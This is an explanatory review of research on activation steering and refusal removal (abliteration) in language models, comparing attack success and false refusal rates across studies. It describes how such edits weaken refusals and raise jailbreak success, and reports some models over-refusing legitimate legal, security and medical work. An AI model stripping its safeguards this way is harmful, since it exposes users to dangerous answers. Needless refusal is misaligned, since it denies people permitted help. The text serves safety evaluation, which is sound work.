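# Safety evaluation after activation-level edits that make language models refuse less

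## What is an activation-level edit, and why would a developer use one to reduce refusals?

An activation-level edit changes the numbers that a large language model computes internally as it processes a prompt and produces an answer. Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers train them to refuse certain requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions, but this training is imperfect, so models still answer some harmful requests and refuse some harmless ones. An activation-level edit can make a model refuse less without retraining. It takes effect immediately, and in its simplest form an operator can adjust its strength or switch it off. However, refusals of harmful and harmless requests partly depend on the same internal signals, so an edit meant to reduce refusals of harmless requests can also reduce refusals of harmful ones.

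### How training produces refusals

A developer first trains a model on a large body of text to predict how a text continues. At this stage the model has little tendency to refuse anything. The developer then trains it on examples of wanted behaviour, including harmful requests paired with refusals. Both stages adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The model learns what to refuse by generalising from the examples rather than from a written list of forbidden topics, and it can generalise from the wrong features.

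Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, traced part of this problem to the wording of the training examples. A typical example answer contains a stock phrase declining the request and a rationale for declining. Their experiments indicate that the stock phrases make models rely on superficial cues, so a model may refuse "Where can I shoot a good photo?" as it would a question about shooting a person. Models trained on the rationales alone made fewer false refusals and remained comparably safe.

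Two rates describe the result of such training. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer, with or without a jailbreak (a prompt written to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse). The false refusal rate is the share of harmless test requests that the model refuses. A developer wants both rates to be low. A model can trivially reach zero on the first by refusing everything, or on the second by refusing nothing.

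Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, measured both rates while they varied only the training method. They started from three models of eight to nine billion weights that had no safety training. Their results for one of these, Google's Gemma-2-9B, show how differently the rates can move:

| Safety training given to Gemma-2-9B | Attack success rate | False refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
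| None | 72.1% | 0.4% |
| Imitation of example answers | 31.0% | 36.0% |
| Imitation of example answers that include written reasoning | 7.9% | 0.8% |
| Comparison of preferred and rejected answers | 0.0% | 31.6% |

Two of the three methods made the model safer but also made it refuse about a third of the harmless prompts. Training on written reasoning avoided this problem here, but the same method left Meta's Llama-3.1-8B with a false refusal rate of 42.8%. The harmless prompts in this test deliberately resemble harmful ones, so these rates are a poor guide to everyday conversation. Attack success rates depend just as much on the choice of harmful prompts, so they mean little unless the test is named. The 7.9% in the table comes from a set of 420 direct and disguised requests, and on a different set of 2,000 adversarial prompts the same model gave harmful answers 38.6% of the time.

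### Activations, layers and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer of the model updates a token's list by adding a result computed from that list and the lists of earlier tokens. These lists are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's list to compute a probability for every possible next token. One token is added to the text, and the process repeats. When a refusal begins with "I'm sorry", the activations have made those words likely before they appear in the text.

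A list of two numbers marks a point on a flat map, and a list of several thousand numbers marks a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. Researchers have found that many concepts correspond, at least approximately, to directions in that space. Steering makes use of this. The operator picks a direction and pushes the activations along it:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the steering vector (a fixed direction) and h′ is the activation that the rest of the model uses. The multiplier α is the steering strength. Nguyen and colleagues follow the convention that v points towards refusal, so a positive α makes refusals more likely and a negative α makes them less likely.

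Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and the model refused whenever the first exceeded 2. A harmless question with violent wording produces the activation (2.5, 4) and a harmful request produces (5, 1), so the model refuses both. Let v be (1, 0). Adding αv with α = −1 moves the harmless question to (1.5, 4) and the harmful request to (4, 1), so the model answers the question and still refuses the request, as a developer would hope. With α = −4, the activations become (−1.5, 4) and (1, 1), and the model answers both.

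In real models, the useful direction combines thousands of activation values, and there is no clean threshold. The activations of harmless and harmful requests can also overlap, in which case no value of α separates them. The effect also depends on the layers at which the operator adds the vector and on the conditions under which the edit is active. A safety evaluation therefore needs to test the whole edited configuration, which is the model together with its exact vector, layers, strength and conditions of use.

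Removing a component sets the first number in the example to zero whatever its value was, so the two activations become (0, 4) and (0, 1). The harmless question and the harmful request then have the same position along the refusal direction, whereas adding a vector moves every activation by the same distance and preserves the gap between them. A weight change can make the removal permanent, which people who share such modified models call abliteration.

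Both operations differ from prompting, which changes only the text the model receives. Developers often begin a conversation with a system prompt, a standing instruction that users do not see, and its wording can shift refusals considerably. Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, put 250 harmless questions to several models of the time. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of them with its original system prompt and 14% without it. For a model from the company Mistral, the rate rose from 0.8% to 9.6% when they added a prompt telling it to behave safely. Prompting takes little effort, but its effect depends on how the model interprets the instruction, and Röttger and colleagues found that system prompts changed behaviour inconsistently.

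Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the weights through further training on examples. It can reshape behaviour more thoroughly, but it requires data, computing time and a new version of the model. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) describes steering as a lightweight alternative that promises targeted control. Steering leaves the stored weights unchanged, and developers can adjust its strength through α. However, the paper's results on jailbreaks give reason to doubt that the edit changes only the behaviour it targets.

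### One refusal direction or several?

Steering a model away from refusals assumes that refusal corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. The best-known evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, it found a single direction that strongly influenced refusal. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful test requests. With the component along that direction removed, they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers, so the edit undid much of their safety training. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions.

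Later work has challenged the claim that only one direction controls refusal more than the claim that a direction can control it. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used a different search method and found several refusal directions that work independently of one another. They also found cone-shaped regions of activation space in which every direction influences refusal. If so, the direction identified in 2024 is one of many, and removing it may not remove everything that produces refusals.

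Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, widened the question to other kinds of non-compliance. They compared 11 categories of prompt, including hate speech, requests for professional advice, questions with missing information and tasks beyond a model's abilities. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions for these categories were clearly distinct, typically about 53 to 66 degrees apart. Yet steering along any of them had almost the same effect, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together as the steering got stronger. The choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal, such as whether the model cited a policy or asked for clarification.

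The second half of that finding probably matters more to a developer than the first. If every refusal direction changes the same overall tendency to refuse, choosing a more specific direction will not by itself limit the edit to unnecessary refusals.

Evidence also suggests that recognising harm and refusing are separate processes. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews 2025 experiments in which Zhao and colleagues found separate directions in a model's activations for harmfulness and refusal. A jailbreak could suppress the refusal while the activations still represented the request as harmful. An edit that reduces refusals may likewise leave the model able to recognise harm but stop that recognition from affecting its answer.

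An edit's effect can also depend on the intermediate steps that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) steered an eight-billion-weight version of DeepSeek-R1 away from refusal on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused every time. The steered model complied in 39% to 43% of cases when they kept its original written reasoning in place, and in 70% without any reasoning. This suggests that the original reasoning had weakened the edit's effect.

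Steering can work on reasoning models. When Yang and colleagues let the model write new reasoning while the edit was active, compliance reached 94%, close to what researchers see in ordinary chat models. This condition resembles normal use, since a deployed model writes new reasoning for each request. With steering switched off again, the new reasoning alone still led to compliance in 48% of cases. The experiment covers one small model, so the exact numbers may not transfer, but it suggests that evaluators who test an edit against stored reasoning will underestimate its effect.

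### Why developers want fewer refusals

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request or, in the definition *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) adopts, withholding a helpful answer when a safe one is possible. One of the paper's examples is a shopkeeper who asks which shoplifting methods to look out for. Röttger and colleagues recorded a clearer case, in which Llama 2 answered a question about where to buy a can of coke with a warning about illegal drugs.

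Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families and found that those that refused more toxic prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer versions in the study tended to refuse fewer harmless prompts than their predecessors. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) tested 72 models, which refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions to a care robot, and found almost no overall correlation between these refusals and safety. Within model families, though, the more cautious versions still tended to refuse more harmless instructions.

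Some current models almost never refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026), a medical test in nine languages, recorded explicit refusals in 0.06% of GPT-5.4's answers and none of Gemini-3-Flash's. Over-refusal is therefore now limited to particular models and kinds of work, where it can be severe.

Criminal law is one of these. Many courts and law firms cannot send confidential files to an outside company, so they use small models that run on their own machines. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) asked four such models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments. Llama 3.1 8B refused 18.8% of the English paragraphs, and 69.0% when the prompt began by stating that the user was legal counsel for a national supreme court. Two of the other models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, refused almost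 nothing with or without the statement. A court with this problem could therefore often solve it by switching models instead of editing one.

People who defend computer networks meet a similar obstacle, because they must discuss attacks to stop them. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, analysed 2,390 requests from a student competition in which teams protect live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, 34.3% of those about analysing malicious software and 43.8% of those about hardening a system against intrusion. These figures count evasive or generic answers as refusals, and the models all date from 2024, so they are a poor guide to current rates. It is more informative that the models refused requests more often when the user said the work was authorised (21.8%, against 11.6% for the rest). Rewording those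 requests without the statement lowered the rate to 13.7%.

That finding matches the Swiss one, and together they partly explain why activation-level edits appeal to developers. The obvious way to fix a wrongful refusal is to tell the model who is asking and why. If that makes the problem worse, a developer has reason to look for a fix that does not depend on how the model interprets the user's words.

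The most extreme figure for a single model comes from medicine. Moëll, Farestam and Beskow (2025), in *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark*, report that Llama 3.1 8B declined 74% of their questions and advised the user to see a doctor, which was useless advice because the questions came from a written examination. The model scored about 6% on an examination for Swedish physicians, while the similarly sized Gemma 2 scored 61%. In mental health, how a model refuses can matter as much as how often it does. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of users and mental health professionals, warns that badly designed refusals can worsen distress and make it harder to get care.

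In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) tried steering as a remedy for over-refusals in systems that fetch documents and pass them to the model along with the user's question. Harmful text in a fetched document can trigger a refusal even when the question is harmless. The researchers steered activations towards regions associated with safe answers, and they report fewer over-refusals on benign medical, chemical and general questions while legitimate refusals remained in place.

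### Hosted models, open-weight models and deployed products

Who can apply such an edit depends on how people get access to the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users can only send it text and receive text back, so only the provider can edit its activations. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and alter. A hospital or a court can therefore steer it to refuse less, and so can a person who wants to remove its safeguards.

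A provider can also add safeguards outside a hosted model. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that detects requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and sends them to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) entered 500 common health questions during the model's first days and found that 48.6% were rerouted. Anthropic had put the share at under 5% of sessions, but that figure covers all uses, so the two are not directly comparable. The researchers did not record whether the second model then answered, so the 48.6% is a rate of rerouting, not refusal.

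Steering Fable 5 to refuse less would not have changed the classifier's decisions in this case, and a classifier of this kind would still work if an edit weakened the model. An open-weight model has such a classifier only if the operator installs one. The small models with the worst over-refusal in the legal and medical studies are open-weight, so the organisations most likely to want an edit can often make one, and they may have no other safeguard between a weakened model and its users.

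It is unclear how often deployed products use steering to reduce refusals. The experiments by Goyal and Daumé and by Maskey and colleagues are research studies, and they do not document a company steering a commercial chatbot this way. Customers of a hosted service could not easily find out either, because they see the model's text but not its activations.

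## Do edits that reduce unnecessary refusals also reduce necessary ones?

Two studies from February 2026 indicate that these edits also reduce necessary refusals, although an ordinary safety test may not detect the reduction. In both, researchers steered small open-weight models towards answering more requests, then measured how the models handled harmful ones. Goyal and Daumé found that the steered models still refused most plainly worded harmful requests but complied with jailbreaks much more often. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, found that steered models refused fewer harmful requests both with and without jailbreaks.

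### Three kinds of specificity

A developer who steers a model wants to change one behaviour and leave everything else alone. Goyal and Daumé call this property specificity and divide it into three checks:

- **General specificity** means that the model keeps its fluency and its unrelated abilities. They measured it with general-knowledge questions, school mathematics problems and a statistical measure of fluency.
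- **Control specificity** means that the model keeps behaviour closely related to the target. After an edit against over-refusal, it should still refuse plainly harmful requests.
- **Robust specificity** means that this related behaviour survives a change in the input, such as a jailbreak placed in front of the harmful request.

An edit can preserve a model's general performance and closely related behaviour in ordinary tests, but that behaviour can still fail under attack. Goyal and Daumé compared 12 earlier works on steering and found that eight had checked fluency or general performance, two had checked closely related behaviour (one only partially), and none had checked whether that behaviour withstood an attack.

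### Plain requests and jailbreaks

Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models with two to eight billion weights. Four of the methods learn a direction from example requests and answers and add it to the activations. The fifth, partial orthogonalization, estimates separate directions for false and genuine refusals, reduces the overlap between them, and removes only what remains of the false-refusal direction.

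The main experiment resembles what a careful developer would do. Partial orthogonalization is designed to protect necessary refusals, and for the other four methods the researchers added harmful requests paired with refusals to the examples of wanted behaviour. They also chose a steering strength at which the model answered many harmless requests that look harmful but few that were actually harmful.

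Most of the edits reduced unnecessary refusals. Llama 3.1 8B originally answered 43% of the hard prompts from OR-Bench, which are harmless but resemble harmful requests. Four of the methods raised that share by between 5 and 57 percentage points, and one lowered it. The edits mostly preserved general abilities. The one large exception was a method that cut Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions from 62% to 33%.

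The next table gives the safety results. A score of 1 means that Llama Guard 2, a Meta model trained to detect harmful content, flagged none of the answers as harmful. The ranges cover all five methods.

| Model | Direct requests, unedited | Direct requests, steered | With jailbreaks, unedited | With jailbreaks, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.97 | 0.87–0.98 | 0.55 | 0.25–0.36 |
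| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.88 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.60 | 0.42–0.55 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.95 | 0.87–0.96 | 0.92 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.44–0.50 |

On direct requests, most changes were too small to distinguish from chance, and Gemma scored slightly higher after steering. The exceptions were drops of 7 to 10 points on the two Llama models. With jailbreaks, every method lowered the score on every model. Llama 3.1 8B lost 19 to 30 points, which the paper's text reports as 35% to 55% of the starting score.

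Each test behind these scores used 2,500 prompts, made by combining 25 known jailbreaks with 100 harmful requests. The jailbreaks were fixed texts, so the test does not show how well someone could do by revising a prompt after each refusal. Three of the four models resisted jailbreaks poorly even before the edit, scoring only 0.55 to 0.60. Llama 3.2 3B resisted them best before the edit and remained well ahead of the others after it.

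Including harmful requests in the examples to protect refusal did little to prevent the loss. Goyal and Daumé repeated the experiment without these requests for the four example-based methods. For three of the methods, the average fall in the jailbreak score across the four models was 17 points with or without the protection. The fourth method lost 5 to 19 points with it and 14 to 32 points without it, but the protected version also did much less to reduce over-refusal. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of hard OR-Bench prompts that the model answered fell by 21 points with the protection and rose by 32 points without it.

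Goyal and Daumé observe that the edits with the largest gains often caused the largest losses, but in their results this is only a loose tendency. On Llama 3.1 8B, one method gained 5 points on each of the two over-refusal tests and lost 23 points of jailbreak resistance, while partial orthogonalization gained 57 points on OR-Bench and lost 25 points of resistance. A developer therefore cannot assume that an edit with small gains will cause only small losses.

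One proposed explanation is that a jailbreak makes the activations of a harmful request resemble those of a harmless one, so an edit that makes a model answer more harmless requests also makes it answer more disguised harmful ones. Steering the same models to rely on a supplied passage instead of memorised facts caused a similar problem. Accuracy without a passage changed by at most 7 points, but accuracy with a misleading passage fell by 10 to 25 points.

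### A larger loss on direct requests

Xiong and colleagues considered a developer who steers a model and then offers it as a hosted service. They built a steering vector from 100 instructions, all harmless, and used it to push three models towards compliance. They made another vector to push the models towards JSON, a text format with labelled fields that other software can read.

They then put the 400 harmful requests of HarmBench, a widely used safety test, to each model. They asked each request directly and also ran an adaptive jailbreak, in which an automated attacker rewrites the request in response to the model's replies. A classifier built for HarmBench decided whether each answer was harmful. The resulting attack success rates were:

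| Model | Edit | Direct requests | With adaptive jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 0% | 77% |
| | Towards compliance | 16% | 94.25% |
| | Towards JSON | 11.5% | 88.75% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 2% | 71% |
| | Towards compliance | 38.5% | 81.25% |
| | Towards JSON | 20% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 7B | None | 3.25% | 71% |
| | Towards compliance | 25.5% | 93.5% |
| | Towards JSON | 15.5% | 90.25% |

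The highest rate in these results is 94.25%. The paper's abstract gives the maximum as "over 80%" and its introduction gives it as up to 99%, so the table is the safer source.

The jailbreak raised attack success on the unedited models from almost nothing to more than 70%, and steering towards compliance added another 10 to 23 points. Unedited Llama 2 resisted 23% of the jailbreak attempts, while the steered version resisted under 6%, so the edit removed about three quarters of the remaining resistance. The change on direct requests also matters, because someone who would never write a jailbreak could get a harmful answer by simply asking. Steered Llama 3 gave one in more than a third of the cases tested.

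### What the developer gets in return

The benefit of the compliance edit also varied widely. Xiong and colleagues tested 100 ordinary harmless prompts and found that steering cut the refusal rate from 9% to 6% on Llama 2, from 2% to 0% on Llama 3 and from 18% to 1% on Gemma. Answer quality, rated separately, also rose on all three models, so a developer who checked only helpfulness would have seen only improvement.

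The edit was a poor tradeoff for Llama 3. It removed two false refusals per 100 harmless prompts but raised the number of harmful answers to the 400 HarmBench requests from 8 to 154. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful and resemble those in HarmBench. At the measured rates, the edited model would answer 198 more harmless requests and give about 37 more harmful answers. If only 10 of the requests were harmful, the increases would be about 200 and four. The two increases would be equal if roughly one request in 19 were harmful.

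Even if the edit prevented as many unnecessary refusals as it added harmful answers, the two would not cancel out, because a harmful answer can do far more damage than an unnecessary refusal. The evidence for the benefit is also much weaker than the evidence for the harm. A difference of two refusals in 100 prompts could easily be chance, but an increase of 146 harmful answers in 400 is too large for that.

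The trade-off depends heavily on how often the model refused harmless requests before the edit. If 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful, the same edit to Gemma would produce about 1,680 more answers to harmless requests and about 22 more harmful answers. An organisation whose model refuses a large share of legitimate requests therefore has more to gain than the Llama 3 figures suggest, but it takes on a comparable risk.

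### Steering towards JSON

Steering a model to produce valid JSON, which has nothing to do with refusals, can also make it comply with more harmful requests. On 100 test prompts, steering raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74% on Llama 2, from 63% to 69% on Llama 3 and from 69% to 81% on Gemma. It also raised attack success on direct HarmBench requests by 11.5 to 18 percentage points, with Llama 2 rising from 0% to 11.5%.

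It is less clear that the JSON direction itself caused this, because Xiong and colleagues did not report a comparison with a random vector, which would show how much any disturbance of the activations weakens safety. In the experiments in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steering in a random direction could raise harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. The increases on Llama 2 and Gemma lie within that range, and only the 18-point increase on Llama 3 is clearly above it. The experiments were not matched, so this comparison cannot show whether the JSON direction was the cause, but the loss of safety is the same for a developer either way.

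The size of the effect also depends on the test. Xiong and colleagues tested the same three models on SorryBench, another set of harmful requests. JSON steering lowered the refusal rate by only 3 to 5 points, according to the judge built for that set. A developer who tested a formatting edit only on SorryBench might consider it harmless.

### Why the studies disagree about direct requests

Goyal and Daumé saw little change on direct harmful requests, while Xiong and colleagues saw attack success rise by 16 to 36.5 points. Several differences in study design could explain the gap, but no experiment has tested them separately.

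Steering strength is a likely cause. Goyal and Daumé rejected strengths that made the model comply with harmful requests. Xiong and colleagues looked for a strength that gave good answers to harmless prompts and a low refusal rate on harmful requests, so their rule favoured a strength that weakened necessary refusals. They tuned the strength on Llama 3, which later showed the largest loss, and used the same value on the other two models. They also edited several layers, whereas Goyal and Daumé edited one.

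The two papers also built their vectors from different examples. Goyal and Daumé used harmless requests that look dangerous, which lie close to the boundary a developer wants to move. Xiong and colleagues used everyday instructions, so their vector captured the general difference between complying and refusing. In a test on Llama 3, adding harmful requests with refusals to their examples cut attack success on direct requests from 36% to 5%. This suggests that the examples matter, but they are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Goyal and Daumé's edits preserved refusals of direct harmful requests without that addition.

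The two groups also used different harmful requests and different judges, and the choice of judge alone can change a result a lot. Xiong and colleagues used two automated judges to measure refusals of SorryBench requests. Steering Llama 3 towards compliance reduced its refusal rate from 25% to 11% under one judge, a fall of 14 percentage points, and from 86% to 30% under the other, a fall of 56 points.

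*SteeringControl* (2025), a benchmark that compares five popular steering methods, found that their success depends on the combination of method, model and behaviour. Disagreement between results is therefore unsurprising, and a good result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

### How strong is the evidence?

All seven models in the main experiments are small and date from 2023 or 2024. Xiong and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, a larger open-weight model from 2025, on 50 HarmBench requests. Steering it towards compliance raised attack success from 0% to 6% on direct requests (three more successes) and from 62% to 84% with the adaptive jailbreak (11 more). The increase with the jailbreak is less likely to be due to chance.

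*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering affects jailbreak success more in larger models, so there is little reason to assume that scale solves the problem. None of these experiments covers the largest current commercial models.

Some of the other comparisons are too small to be convincing on their own, though their results are all in the same direction as those of the 400-request test. Xiong and colleagues tried two further adaptive attacks on Llama 2, again with 50 requests. Steering towards compliance raised the success rate of one attack from 10% to 20% (five cases) and that of the other from 20% to 34% (seven cases). With JSON steering, the differences were two and three cases.

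*Steering Externalities* reports 81.25% attack success in its main results for steered Llama 3 with the adaptive jailbreak, but 93% for what appears to be the same combination in its test of a safer vector. The direction of the jailbreak results is therefore more reliable than their exact size. The paper's abstract is also more cautious in the ICML 2026 conference version, where benign steering "can erode" the safety margin, than in the February version, where it "systematically erodes" it.

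In *OPIUM*, another group (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) also found a loss of safety on direct requests, using the same HarmBench classifier. They steered Qwen 2.5 7B towards accepting correction from its operators, a trait with no obvious connection to answering harmful requests, and attack success on 320 direct requests rose from 28.7% to 45.0%. *OPIUM* is a workshop paper that grew out of a university course project, but its result makes it less likely that the loss was specific to Xiong and colleagues' edit.

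In the same paper, Aravindan and colleagues also steered models towards refusal. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this reduced attack success from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also reduced the share of harmless prompts that the model answered in full, from 56.3% to 38.4%. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern with smaller changes. As in Joad and colleagues' experiments, necessary and unnecessary refusals changed in the same direction.

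That does not mean a model must comply with more harmful prompts to refuse fewer harmless ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) compared 21 models and found almost no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (−0.03, where 0 means no linear relationship). One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7% of the harmless prompts but still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. Cui and colleagues had found a strong link among older models. However, separately trained models differ in many training choices that a steering vector does not reproduce.

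In the best counterexample among edits, García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus (2025, *Refusal Steering*) steered a much larger model, an 80-billion-weight Qwen, to stop refusing politically sensitive questions, such as those about Chinese politics. They report that this worked almost completely, and that the model remained safe on JailbreakBench, the test from which Goyal and Daumé drew their direct harmful requests. They also chose their settings to disturb ordinary answers as little as possible. They work for Multiverse Computing, which presents the method as practical for deployment, so an independent replication would be valuable. Their task may also have been easier, because political questions have less in common with harmful requests than the prompts in an over-refusal test, which are deliberately written to resemble them.

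## Can an edit with a different purpose weaken refusal too?

An edit made for another purpose can weaken refusals, sometimes as much as an edit aimed at them. Xiong and colleagues saw this when steering towards JSON, and Aravindan and colleagues saw it when steering towards accepting correction. Other researchers have since tested personality traits, everyday concepts and random directions. Many of these edits made models easier to misuse, but some had the opposite effect, and it is hard to predict which will happen from an edit's purpose.

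### Steering towards personality traits

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues audited steering vectors for nine traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness and self-awareness. They built the vectors with contrastive activation addition, a widely used method that takes the average difference in activations between answers that show a trait and answers that do not. They steered four Qwen models with 3 to 32 billion weights, plus one Llama and one Gemma model with 7 billion weights each.

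Each model received the harmful requests from JailbreakBench, both on their own and inside two simple, fixed jailbreak templates. Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points for some traits and lowered it by up to 50 for others.

Those are the extremes. The next table gives the average size of the change, up or down, in percentage points across all traits and steering strengths.

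| Model | Direct requests | First jailbreak template | Second jailbreak template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3B | 3.65 | 1.43 | 3.34 |
| Qwen 7B | 2.87 | 13.45 | 8.21 |
| Qwen 14B | 3.33 | 20.64 | 15.56 |
| Qwen 32B | 2.21 | 12.74 | 17.85 |
| Llama 7B | 1.54 | 2.82 | 4.88 |
| Gemma 7B | 4.20 | 5.64 | 4.28 |

Direct requests revealed little, as in Goyal and Daumé's experiments. For example, Qwen 14B refused a direct request for help with counterfeiting money both with and without steering towards sycophancy. It also refused both jailbreak versions of the request without steering, but complied with both when steered.

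Li and colleagues report that the effect grows with model size. The averages for Qwen rise steeply between 3 and 14 billion parameters, but from 14 to 32 billion they rise for one template and fall for the other. Model family also seems to matter, since scores for Llama and Gemma changed less under the jailbreaks than those for the Qwen model of the same size. Each result comes from a single run, so differences of a few points mean little.

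Ordinary tests of ability would not have revealed most of this. The researchers ran a broad multiple-choice exam for three of the traits, including two that had some of the larger effects on safety. Accuracy changed by at most 3.2 points on four of the six models. One of the four, Gemma, scored 22% throughout, below the 25% expected from guessing, so its stability is weak evidence.

### Random directions and everyday concepts

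A link between refusal and a trait such as sycophancy is not very surprising, because the trait affects how a model responds to its users. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov and colleagues tested directions with no obvious link to refusal. They steered three models of seven to eight billion weights in 1,000 random directions each, and Llama 3.1 8B with 1,000 interpretable features.

The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as Python programming, and an operator can strengthen that concept by steering along the feature's direction. Developers like this method because they can see which concept they are steering towards.

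Without steering, the models complied with none of the 100 harmful requests. Steering with random directions produced harmful answers in 4.6% of cases on Llama and 3.8% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Steering with the interpretable features also produced harmful answers in 4.6% of cases on Llama. The comparison is rough because the researchers steered at different layers for the two kinds of direction, but it gives no sign that interpretable features are safer than random directions. At the strength they used for random directions, Llama's accuracy on the same kind of multiple-choice exam fell by less than 1%.

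These rates are low compared with those of a deliberate jailbreak, but the requests were plainly worded, and the models had always refused them. The rates also vary by subject. Random steering made Llama comply with 13% of requests about fraud and deception but only 0.1% of those about economic harm.

Of the 1,000 features, 817 drew a harmful answer to at least one request. This count adds little to the average rate, because a feature that produces four or five harmful answers per 100 requests will nearly always produce at least one. The paper gives two counts for features that drew at least five harmful answers, 353 in its text and 668 in a caption. The lower count is more plausible, because 387 of the random directions, which had the same average rate, drew at least five.

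The features that did the most damage had innocent labels, such as presenting a list of options or verbs that express possibility. Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama with one innocently labelled feature through a company's public steering service, using the default settings, and the model wrote scam and blackmail messages on request. They chose the feature because it had done badly in the earlier tests, so this shows that such a failure can happen in a real service, but not how often.

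Several of those answers opened with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful content. A test that checks only for an apology or a warning at the start could count them as safe. The researchers' automated judge ignored disclaimers and counted incoherent answers as safe. People checked 100 answers that it had marked as harmful and agreed that 94 were harmful.

### Steering vectors taken from a misaligned model

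In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and found that it also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) examines whether steering can have the same effect.

Researchers fine-tuned six models on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code and measured how this changed the models' activations. They then used the average change as a steering vector on the original models. The next table gives the share of 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a widely used safety test, that received a harmful, coherent answer.

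| Model | Unedited | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.00% | 11.50% | 18.21% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.32% | 13.42% | 19.81% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.00% | 19.81% | 23.32% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.60% | 21.73% | 57.51% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.88% | 1.92% | 11.18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.24% | 0.64% | 20.45% |

On a second set of 300 harmful requests, the steered models gave harmful answers 15% to 62% of the time, again more often than the fine-tuned models. Cao and colleagues added a multiple of the measured change, so steering pushed the activations further in that direction than fine-tuning had. The comparison therefore does not show that steering is inherently more dangerous than fine-tuning.

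The paper's title also claims more than these figures establish. A model with emergent misalignment volunteers harmful advice or opinions in response to innocent questions, and it may still refuse direct harmful requests. Both of the paper's tests consist of harmful requests, so the results largely measure lost refusals.

Cao and colleagues cite an experiment that comes closer to the original meaning. Dunefsky and Cohan (2025) found that vectors for making a model write vulnerable code also led it to give harmful answers to unrelated, open-ended questions. A test made up only of harmful requests cannot detect a model that gives dangerous advice in response to harmless questions.

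The content of the fine-tuning examples made a large difference. When Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen3.5-27B with secure code, the resulting vector led to no harmful answers on either test, and nearly all the answers were coherent. This is good evidence that some edits leave refusals intact. But the model fine-tuned on the same secure code gave harmful answers to 9.90% and 15.00% of the requests on the two tests.

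Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers on the same model. No responsible developer would steer towards any of these deliberately, but one who builds a vector from a fine-tuned model may not notice flawed examples in the training data, and the vector can carry the effects of those examples into another copy of the model.

The experiment also shows how a broken model can look safe on a test. At the weakest of five steering strengths, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers to 0.32% of the StrongREJECT requests. The rate rose to 37.38% at the middle strength and fell to zero at the strongest, where only four of the 313 answers were coherent.

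### Side effects beyond refusal

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) tested for a wider range of side effects with their benchmark *SteeringSafety*, originally called SteeringControl. It covers nine areas of behaviour with 18 datasets. They applied its five steering methods to three models with two to eight billion weights. Some edits suppressed refusals, and others aimed to reduce bias or hallucinations (false or unsupported statements). After each edit, they measured the other areas as well as the target.

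They summarise the unintended changes in a single number, which they call entanglement:

E = √( (1/n) × Σ (y′ᵢ − yᵢ)² )

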